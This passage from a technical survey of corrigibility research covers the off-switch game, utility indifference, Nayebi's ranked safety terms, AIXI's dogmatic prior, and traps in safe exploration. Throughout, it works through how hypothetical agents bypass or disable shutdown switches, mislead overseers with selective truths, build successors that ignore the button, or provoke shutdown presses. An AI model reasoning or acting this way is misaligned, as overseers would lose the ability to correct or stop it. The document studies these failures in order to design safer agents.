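The guarantees for BoMAI and the embedded version of AIXI apply only if the truth is among their hypotheses. The lawnmower's hypotheses included the truth, but its prior gave the true *q* a probability of only 10%, so the mower still took the short cut. A well-known proposal for keeping AI systems under human control is to leave a robot uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. This can fail if the robot's hypotheses leave out the truth or if its prior gives the truth too little probability.

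### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the idea with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. Its objective is to maximize the human's utility, but only the human knows *U*. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

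A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average under the robot's own probabilities. Acting at once has expected value E[*U*], and switching itself off has value 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is never worse than either option. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

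Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to *U* = +10 and 0.4 to *U* = −10. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and waiting is worth 6.

Waiting has this advantage because the human's decision depends on *U*. If lightning hit the switch with some fixed probability, waiting would be worth only a fraction of what acting is worth, and the robot would always do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

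Suppose the human makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this falls to 2, the value of bypassing the switch, so at higher error rates the robot prefers to bypass it. More generally, a robot that is at least 50% sure of +10 over −10 waits only if *e* is lower than its own chance of being wrong. Bypassing the switch can be the right policy. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

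Suppose the robot is certain that *U* is +10 when it is really −10. The robot calculates that acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − *e*), so it bypasses the switch whenever *e* is above zero. It would do so even if the human made only one mistake in a million decisions and would almost certainly have stopped it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of *U* has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

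Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Which human mistakes matter?

The original analysis covered only one pattern of human error, in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, and assumed that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief and any pattern of error. In its model, the robot prefers to bypass the switch when it expects the benefit lost through wrong refusals to exceed the harm prevented by right ones.

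The robot therefore treats cautious and lax overseers very differently. In the example above, suppose the human refuses every bad action but also refuses 70% of the good ones. Wrong refusals lose 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.2 in expected value, and right refusals prevent a loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the robot bypasses the switch. If the human instead approves every good action and 90% of the bad ones, there are no wrong refusals, so the robot waits for the human's decision even though the human rarely stops it.

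The corollary that should state this condition is missing a term. As printed, it implies that the robot never prefers to bypass the switch, but the 6 − 10*e* example shows that it can. The formula in the proof of the main theorem gives the correct values.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object to Wängberg and colleagues' model because it represents a fallible human as someone who sometimes tries to minimize utility, and because its robot never learns what the human prefers. In their own version, the robot learns from preferences the human reports. They prove that a rational human can always keep the robot under supervision. If the human is rational only within cognitive limits, keeping the robot under supervision requires it to represent its uncertainty about the human's utility explicitly,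 though this may not be enough.

Benavoli and colleagues also point out that people who have to choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently next time, even when they are careful. A robot that assumes people can rank every option will mistake this for irrationality.

### Why a small error rate can be enough

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that the robot may stop waiting at a much lower error rate than 40%. In its example, a robot, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice always answers correctly, the average value is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε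 exceeds about 1.2%.

A 2% error rate is too high even though Rob thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel. A hotel she dislikes lowers her utility by only 5 on average, while wrongly refusing one she likes lowers it by 45. Neth thinks advanced AI systems will plausibly expect some misleading answers, since speech gets garbled and people lie about their preferences, even to themselves.

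The comparison with the value of information can also mislead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument exactly analogous to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. But deferring means doing what Alice says, whereas information leaves Rob free to choose. When ε is 2%, Rob would be willing to hear her answer but would still book the hotel whatever she said. Neth adds that the information theorem also makes demanding assumptions, including that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and an agent that knows it is a physical system should allow for faults in its own updating. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may also avoid information because it might mislead.

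A robot should arguably sometimes ignore people who are probably mistaken, and Neth agrees that Rob's reasoning looks acceptable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch proposal was supposed to protect people when designers fail to specify correctly what they want. Whether Rob defers depends on his prior over what people want, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that nobody has shown that refusals to defer would be rare, and that even one could be irreversible. He doesn't estimate how often they would happen, so his argument defeats the guarantee but doesn't show that the method usually fails.

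### A robot with a sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey had already worked out how much harm a bad model could do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

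The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, as the proposal recommends, and it still learns from the human's instructions. But its uncertainty no longer helps, because it thinks the risky action is better than the safe one for every value of θ. It therefore takes the risky action regardless of what the human tells it. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise the average by at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give.

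Carey then adds a point at which the human can order the robot to shut down. The faulty robot ignores the order for the same reason it ignored the advice. The earlier theorems don't apply to this robot because they assume that it draws the correct conclusions about θ from what it sees. Carey notes that an incorrect prior would cause the same problem as the sign error.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

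Even a robot that starts out suitably uncertain about what people want will gradually lose that uncertainty, because everything people do is evidence. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to wait for their decisions and acts on its best estimate. A robot that foresees this may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and act later. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this problem of *fully updated deference* as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its example, an AI built to satisfy human preferences decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, and is unsure only about the color. Because every hypothesis it considers involves paperclips, it can treat a person reaching for the off switch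 only as evidence about the color.

The off-switch game excludes this problem because the robot can learn only from the human's decision, a limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot could also disable the switch, study the human until it knew whether *U* was positive, and act only if it was. If the study reduces the robot's payoff by *c*, this option is worth 6 − *c*, compared with 6 − 10*e* for waiting. When the human errs 10% of the time (*e* = 0.1), the robot prefers to disable the switch if *c* is less than 1.

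Defenders of the approach reply that the objection conflates two situations. If the robot's hypotheses include people's true preferences, a robot that has finished learning knows what those people want and is right, by their standards, to resist a mistaken shutdown. The defenders think it unreasonable to expect a rational agent to accept correction forever from people who know less than it does. If the hypotheses don't include the true preferences, the fault is in the prior, and such mistakes threaten almost any approach to alignment.

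Critics can accept most of this and still reject the approach. They wanted an AI system that accepts shutdown because they didn't expect anyone to get the prior right, and making the system uncertain about preferences still requires getting the prior right. The two sides also disagree about how soon the problem will matter. Uncertainty could be useful while the robot still has a lot to learn, and some defenders hope that research on human decision-making will improve the priors fast enough to keep up with AI.

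Besides a prior that includes the truth, the defenders' first case requires the robot to see evidence that distinguishes people's true preferences from the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't always provide this evidence.

### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's hypotheses include the truth whenever the world is computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can still behave very badly. AIXI's prior favors shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of language makes little difference, because it changes the number of mistakes by no more than a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for an agent that acts.

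The theorem assumes rewards are scaled so that every policy is worth between 0 and 1. For any computable policy and any threshold ε above zero, there is a universal prior, one that gives every computable environment some weight, under which AIXI follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above ε.

They construct this prior in three steps:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior, and let ξ be the mixture of environments it describes.
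2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever.
3. Combine ν and ξ in the ratio of 1 to ε.

While AIXI follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change the ratio. It therefore always assigns a probability of 1/(1 + ε) to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from the policy. Even if departing would otherwise bring the maximum reward, its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI will follow any policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum.

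Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*, because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy by leading it to expect zero reward forever if it deviates. Suppose AIXI earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third digit right. AIXI will earn a third of the points, while random guessing would earn half. It never finds out that there is no penalty for deviating, because it would have to deviate to do so.

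The result undermined the existing claims that AIXI was optimal. One claim was that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that, from the point where the two first differ, always rewards the policy and gives the rival nothing.

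Another claim was that AIXI has the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. A prior sets the weights in this average, and AIXI comes first only if that prior is the same as its own. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a test that uses a different prior, and on some tests an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. None of this exposes a mistake in the original proofs. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's intelligence depends on the choice of language.

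Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that a language producing a dogmatic prior would be an unnatural choice, but they point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to require short translations to and from some standard language, but a dogmatic language may meet that requirement. When ε is 0.01, programs in the standard language need only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. The length of the translation in the other direction depends partly on how complicated the policy is, so it may also be short for a policy as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also doesn't specify which language should be the standard.

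The underlying problem is that AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct its prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible whatever language is used to define its prior. But BayesExp has to try actions that it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the best policy available there is easy to find, even though it earns almost nothing.

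### Does the truth have to be among the hypotheses?

*Realizability* is the assumption that the agent gives the true environment positive probability. The dogmatic prior shows that realizability doesn't guarantee good behavior. Without realizability, more evidence can make an agent more confident in something false.

Suppose the lawnmower considers only two hypotheses, that the short cut ends in the ditch 1% or 50% of the time. The true figure is 14%. Its owner gives it records of 1,000 trips by the short cut, 140 of which ended in the ditch. Both hypotheses fit badly, but the 1% hypothesis fits better, by a factor of more than 10^17. The mower becomes virtually certain that the short cut is safe and values it at 9.9. The short cut's true value is 8.6, less than the 9 for the long way.

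Unlike the guarantees for BoMAI and the embedded agent, the off-switch theorem doesn't need realizability if the human is perfectly rational, because waiting for the human is then never worse than the robot's other options, whatever the robot believes. When the human is fallible, the theorem holds only if the robot gives enough weight to the possibility that its action is harmful. The power-seeking theorems avoid assuming realizability only by making the stronger assumption that the agent already has the best policy for its true environment.

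An agent can assume less by replacing its single prior with a set of priors and judging each option by its lowest expected value across the set. In the off-switch game, this can help or hurt. If the human errs 10% of the time and the robot knows only that its own chance of being right is between 40% and 80%, acting is worth −2 at worst and waiting is worth 3 at worst, so the robot waits. If the robot is 60% sure it is right but knows only that the human's error rate is between 0 and 50%, waiting is worth 1 at worst and acting is worth 2, so the robot bypasses the switch. Neth warns that agents designed to handle imprecise probabilities may no longer want to learn people's preferences.

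A second approach is to let the robot check its own model. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey the human for a trial period and keep obeying afterward if its model predicted the human's instructions badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. Its predictions during the trial look perfect, so it passes the check despite this fault and starts choosing for itself.

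Other proposals try to make shutdown independent of what the robot believes about human preferences. Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's other tasks, so no success at those tasks could justify evading the instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of specified utility functions guarantees corrigibility in an adapted, single-round off-switch game with partial observability.

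Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that still works when the rest of the system contains serious errors. In his example, hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders lets the human earn 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoids the place where the human can give the order if another route is available. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, which earns nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works if the detour slightly lowers its reward, but fails if the detour slightly raises it, for instance because the robot can reuse the switch's parts. The module therefore needs a robot that has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, even when the robot's prior, reward function and list of actions are wrong. Carey thought such a system was quite feasible but left its design to others.

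## What if the model leaves out actions the agent could take?

Carey wanted a shutdown module that would keep working even if the robot's list of actions was wrong. Safety theorems rarely guarantee this. A theorem of this kind starts from an *action space*, the complete list of actions the model allows, and the proof shows which of them the agent will choose. The proof doesn't cover actions missing from that list. For example, the lawnmower theorem compared the long way with the short cut, but the real mower could also drive through the flower bed.

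A mower that knows only two routes will never find the flower bed, so leaving the route there out of the model does no harm until the mower gets better at searching. Suppose that one in every 100,000 plans the model leaves out would let an agent disable its off switch and benefit from doing so. An agent that considers ten of these missing plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding one that works, while an agent that considers a million will almost certainly find one.

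Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a real case of such a discovery. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the designs used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

Soares and colleagues advise against solving this problem by penalizing each bad action. If an agent would benefit from deceiving its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if the search fails, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues prefer an agent that has nothing to gain from such a search.

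### A shutdown button between two moves

In the model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees whether they pressed it and acts again. The programmers have one utility function, *U*ₙ, for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, *U*ₛ, that favors shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when they press the button, has no reason to prevent or cause a press, makes any successors it builds obey the button too, and otherwise pursues *U*ₙ.

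The obvious combination uses *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10, the chance of a press is 50%, and the agent can give up 1 unit of that work to block the button. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent gets 6 on average by leaving the button alone and 9 by blocking it. If shutting down is worth 20, it gets 15 on average by leaving the button alone and 18.9 by giving up 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 90%.

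Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that wants to be shut down might do deliberate harm to make the programmers press its shutdown button if it couldn't reach the button itself. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building such agents and argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, partly because an agent with access to its own button will simply press it. Which prediction is right depends partly on whether pressing the button is one of the agent's available actions.

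A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example, but only while the work stays worth 10. An agent that won the lottery would have more to lose from shutdown and would start to resist it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) suggested a way to deal with this. Armstrong imagined a person ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. The system could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he considered making it indifferent to being blown up.

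Soares and colleagues study a version of *utility indifference* in which the agent receives *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does. Here *a*₁ is the agent's first action, and

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁].

The adjustment adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore the same whether or not anybody presses the button, so it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. Since *f* doesn't depend on the second action, the agent still shuts down when it sees a press.

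### How indifference fails

Soares and colleagues found two serious problems themselves, one of which concerns successors. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Software that obeys the shutdown button lowers the value of the agent's normal work from 10 to 9.99. Software that ignores the button leaves that value at 10, but the machines keep running after someone presses it, which has a value of −1,000,000 under *U*ₛ. The adjustment subtracts the value the agent expects under *U*ₛ, so it cancels the −1,000,000. The agent then compares 10 with 9.99 and writes the software that ignores the button.

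This problem could not have shown up in the simple design with a fixed reward, because the reward for shutting down depended only on the agent's own last action. It appeared when Soares and colleagues let the agent build things that keep running after it stops.

The other problem is that the agent can gain by arranging when the button gets pressed. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so E[*U*ₙ | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to destructive behavior after bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button. It would also have reason to interfere with programmers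 who tended to press the button after good news.

The indifference theorem is still true, and it covers every action in any finite list. It shows that the agent won't sacrifice normal utility to change the chance that the button is pressed. But building the arm raises the utility the agent calculates, so it sacrifices nothing. Soares and colleagues had cautioned that manipulation need not involve the kind of sacrifice they analyzed. They thought a different way of evaluating hypothetical actions might solve the coin problem, but that successors would be harder. They also noted that nobody had defined shutdown for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and taking the building down might require parts of the agent to run for days.

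### The moves missing from the off-switch game

In the off-switch game, the robot can't tell the human anything, hide anything, damage the switch while it waits, or build another robot. Leaving out these actions doesn't matter if the human is perfectly rational, because waiting is then the robot's best option.

Leaving out an action matters when the human makes mistakes. In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Suppose the human errs 45% of the time and the robot physically cannot bypass the switch. Waiting is worth 1.5 and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot in the model waits. But if the robot could talk the human into approving everything, an action the model leaves out, it would get 2, the same as from bypassing the switch. To an observer, it would still appear to be waiting for permission.

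### Five terms in strict order

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi adds messages to the game and gives the agent five separate utility terms. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. The last column shows one set of weights that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

| Term | Score | Example weight |
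|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 500 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the predicted chance that the switch works | 400 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 300 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a chosen set of other measures | 250 |
| Task | Anything from −*B* to *B*, here −10 to 10 | 1 |

Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights and *c* for the size of the smallest nonzero low-impact penalty, here 0.1. The weights must decrease down the table and satisfy

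- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₄ > (2*B*/*c*)α₅.

With these numbers, the agent loses 1,000 points if it acts without permission. Even if it gained as much as possible on truthfulness, low impact and the task, it would recover only 600 + 250 + 20 = 870. The smallest side effect loses it 25 points, which is more than the 20 it can gain from the task.

The theorem covers a single round, in which every optimal agent waits for the human, does not change the predicted chance that the switch works, sends only true messages, has no measured side effects, and pursues its task within those limits. This holds however often the human makes mistakes, because the agent earns its points for waiting whatever the human decides. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, this agent doesn't have to trust the human's judgment.

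The result can still be bad for people. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, so the agent waits, gets approval and does harm. To guarantee that the human benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that shutdown is worth at least 0 on average beforehand and that the human switches the agent off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown.

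A further theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors in learning and planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. To prevent the agent from breaking a rule now for the sake of later rounds, each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅, where γ is the discount factor. The low-impact margin is less than α₄ and the sum is more than 4α₄, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9. The agent then values a reward two rounds away at less than about 1% of the same reward now. The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. For ten rounds and a γ of 0.1, it multiplies the agent's errors by more than a billion.

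In an online discussion, a commenter argued that an agent with ranked goals will in practice attend only to the top one, unless it is short-sighted and certain about the consequences of its actions. Nayebi replied that the four safety terms each test a single step, so only the task requires looking ahead. The commenter accepted that this is true of the mathematics but thought the challenge was making a real AI system that short-sighted about safety.

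Nayebi has narrowed the paper's claims. The July 2025 version introduced "the first implementable framework for corrigibility". The November revision changed this to a formal solution "in the off-switch game", and the version published in February 2026 adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Do the terms measure what they should?

The switch-access term was originally always zero, so it measured nothing. In the July version, Nayebi defined the shutdown states to include every state that results when the agent waits and the human replies "off". The switch counted as working if that sequence led to a shutdown state, which by definition it always did. Even if somebody had cut the switch's wire and the agent had carried on, the resulting state would have counted as shutdown. This is a *misformalization*, a formal statement whose meaning differs from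 what its author intended.

The February version defines shutdown states as those in which the agent is actually off, so a cut wire now counts as a broken switch. This change did not affect the theorem, because its proof never uses the definition. The proof relies on the statement "Waiting never disables the switch", which is true if waiting means doing nothing else.

Another commenter wanted the core values to include not killing all the humans, since nobody can correct an AI system if everyone is dead. The commenter asked whether this required a sixth term. Nayebi said it could be one of the measures in the low-impact term. The commenter thought that was rather far down the list, because deference and an off switch are pointless without people. Nayebi agreed that it could go in the switch-access term but thought the low-impact term was enough, because killing everyone would close off many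 future options at once.

That answer depends on which measures the designer picks, and the proof works for any set of them. The February version suggests measuring whether something outside the agent could still switch it off, and whether the agent's values are unchanged. Both measures could stay the same even if everyone died, since a timer could still operate the switch. The agent still needs permission to act, so the danger is that a human approves a plan without foreseeing its consequences.

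The agent can also influence that approval. The truthfulness term rules out lies, but in the last step of the proof, the agent chooses among true messages with no measured side effects. It picks the one that leads to the best task score, given how the human will respond. If the task score is wrong, which is when people most need the off switch, the agent may do best by listing a plan's real advantages and leaving out its fatal flaw. Nayebi answers that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but again, this works only if the measures detect the outcome.

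In the game with many rounds, launching a new agent is one of the listed actions, and the new agent automatically receives the same five terms, so it obeys the switch by definition. But Nayebi's examples of other actions include writing. If the agent writes a program that somebody later runs, that program is also a successor, but the launch action didn't create it, so it doesn't automatically receive the five terms.

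### Covering actions nobody listed

Adding actions to a model repairs some of its faults. Once the off-switch game includes messages, Nayebi can rule out lying. But ruling something out requires defining it, and the definitions of a working switch, a side effect and a successor all left gaps. This is still an improvement, because people can test a few definitions more easily than they can list everything an agent might do. For example, anyone who tested the original switch definition on a cut wire would have found the mistake.

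A theorem can cover actions nobody has thought of only by restricting their effects. The low-impact term is meant to do this by penalizing any action that changes the measures. For this to work, the agent must predict those changes correctly and have a penalty for every possible action. In July 2025, Nayebi wrote that extending the penalty to robotics and code generation was unfinished work, because the possible actions there are continuous or too numerous to list.

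Cohen and colleagues' sealed room physically restricts what BoMAI can affect, so nobody has to list the messages BoMAI might send. The guarantee then depends on the room, which engineers can inspect.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restricts the environment instead. He adds a safety layer to an agent that maximizes utility and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", while acknowledging that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break it. In a forum exchange, Turner objected that Holtman claimed more in the abstract than a formal property could deliver. He asked how an agent that receives only a signal from its off switch could tell whether a person had pressed the switch or a rock had fallen on it. Holtman replied that such proofs always depend on boundary conditions and that he was offering a low risk of failure, not zero.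 His non-hostility condition covers dangers that nobody has listed, but to check whether a real environment meets it, someone has to work out what could break the layer, including anything the agent might cause.

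## Can the agent recover from its mistakes?

An agent that doesn't know what could go wrong in its environment can find out by trying things, as long as it survives the attempts. The lawnmower model covered a single trip. Suppose the mower now goes out every day and has to learn about the garden as it works:

Dock ⇄ Lawn → Ditch

The mower can move repeatedly between the Dock and the Lawn, but it cannot get out of the Ditch. The Ditch is a *trap*, a state or set of states that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve and from which it cannot return. If the owner lifts the mower out every evening, the diagram gains an arrow from the Ditch to the Lawn, and the mower can get from any state to any other. Such an environment is *communicating*, though many papers loosely call it ergodic.

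*Recoverability* is a less strict condition. It requires only that the agent can still come close to the best achievable future reward, whatever it did earlier. A mower that wrecks its dock can never return to that dock, but it has recovered if it finds another that is just as good.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called Heaven or Hell to show why traps are hard for a learner. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

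Learning theory measures failure by *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Suppose the agent's first action, left or right, sends it permanently to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 per step, or to Hell, where it receives 0. Over *T* steps, the wrong choice loses *T* − 1. Swapping the two actions gives a second environment that looks the same until the agent has chosen. If the agent goes left with probability *p*, its expected regret is (1 − *p*)(*T* − 1) in the environment where left leads to Heaven and *p*(*T* − 1) in the other. These add up to *T* − 1, so in at least one environment the expected regret is at least half the available reward. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the evidence arrives only after the choice. A prior may favor one action, but then the result depends on how good the prior is.

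### How the usual guarantees avoid the problem

A standard guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites such a guarantee for environments without traps. After *t* steps, regret is at most on the order of *dS*√(*At*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. The diameter *d* is the average number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another, for the pair farthest apart. Running four times as long halves the bound on the average loss. But if the garden has a ditch with no way out, *d* is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss.

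Other guarantees allow fatal errors and don't count them. In episodic learning, somebody resets the agent at regular intervals. Alternatively, researchers compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state, so an agent like Lattimore's BayesExp can meet its standard even in a trap.

That standard is called *asymptotic optimality*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap disappears only on average over time. Leike used recoverability to connect this standard to regret, and proved that the regret of one asymptotically optimal method, Thompson sampling, grows slowly in recoverable environments.

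Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with regret guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Entering traps is acceptable in a simulator, but not on a real spaceship or in surgery, if the simulator leaves out details that matter. Theorists also assume communicating environments for other purposes, such as proving a theorem about whether capable agents must have a model of their world.

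### The cost of trying everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) ask what happens to asymptotically optimal agents when traps exist. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities.

Their main theorem is about a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a true environment that "satisfies the No Heaven Assumption", meaning that no sequence of actions brings the agent close to the maximum reward forever. The conclusion is that "for any event E, with P-probability 1: E happens or becomes inaccessible", where P gives the probabilities under the agent's policy and the environment. An event is accessible if the agent keeps finding itself in some recognizable situation where a fixed plan would bring the event about with at least a fixed probability. For weakly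 optimal agents, the event regularly happens or stops being accessible.

To see why, suppose the mower can jump the ditch, with a 1% chance of being destroyed each time. After 100 jumps that gained it nothing, it decides to stop. Now imagine a garden identical to the real one so far, but where the 101st jump brings maximum reward forever. A computer program could simulate that garden, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too, and it can't if it never jumps again. The same argument applies after any number of jumps, so the agent has to keep jumping forever. It has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 jumps and zero chance of surviving forever. The No Heaven Assumption is necessary because an agent that already gets the maximum reward has nothing to gain from another jump. Cohen and colleagues add that the results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without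 the assumption.

The proof is as much a criticism of asymptotic optimality as a warning about exploration. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he might have been missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has a safe action with a reward of 0.5. Its other action gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to the rewards never starting. At first, trying this action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it ever will falls to 1/103. The expected value of another try is then less than 0.46, so the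 agent stops trying. If the rewards were due to start at step 200, the agent will miss half the available reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop at some point, given what their theorem implies for agents that don't. But when AIXI stops depends on its prior, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can make it stop much too early.

The theorem proves only that the agent's destruction happens or becomes inaccessible, which is weaker than the word "incapacitated" implies. Cohen and colleagues argue that if a capable agent in the real world can't find any way to destroy itself, it must have lost a great deal of ability, though they accept that this isn't true of a chess program. They also admit that destruction might become inaccessible for esoteric reasons, but the reason could also be ordinary. If the owner fills in the ditch, the mower can no longer be destroyed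 there, but it works as well as before. The theorem also sets no time limit, so it doesn't establish that an agent will come to harm within any period people care about.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible despite Heaven or Hell into three groups:

- The agent can recover from every error. This includes communicating environments, regular resets, and comparisons that ignore earlier errors.
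- The agent has enough prior knowledge. For instance, it knows which actions cause a catastrophe, or it starts with a safe policy.
- The agent can get help from someone who knows the environment better.

Cohen and colleagues describe an idealized agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The mentor can be far from optimal, but people have to trust it not to cause the disaster they are worried about. The true environment and the mentor's policy both have to be among Mentee's hypotheses.

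Kosoy proves a bound on regret for a more limited setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. The advisor must be *ε-sane*, meaning that in every state it avoids actions that destroy long-term value and takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

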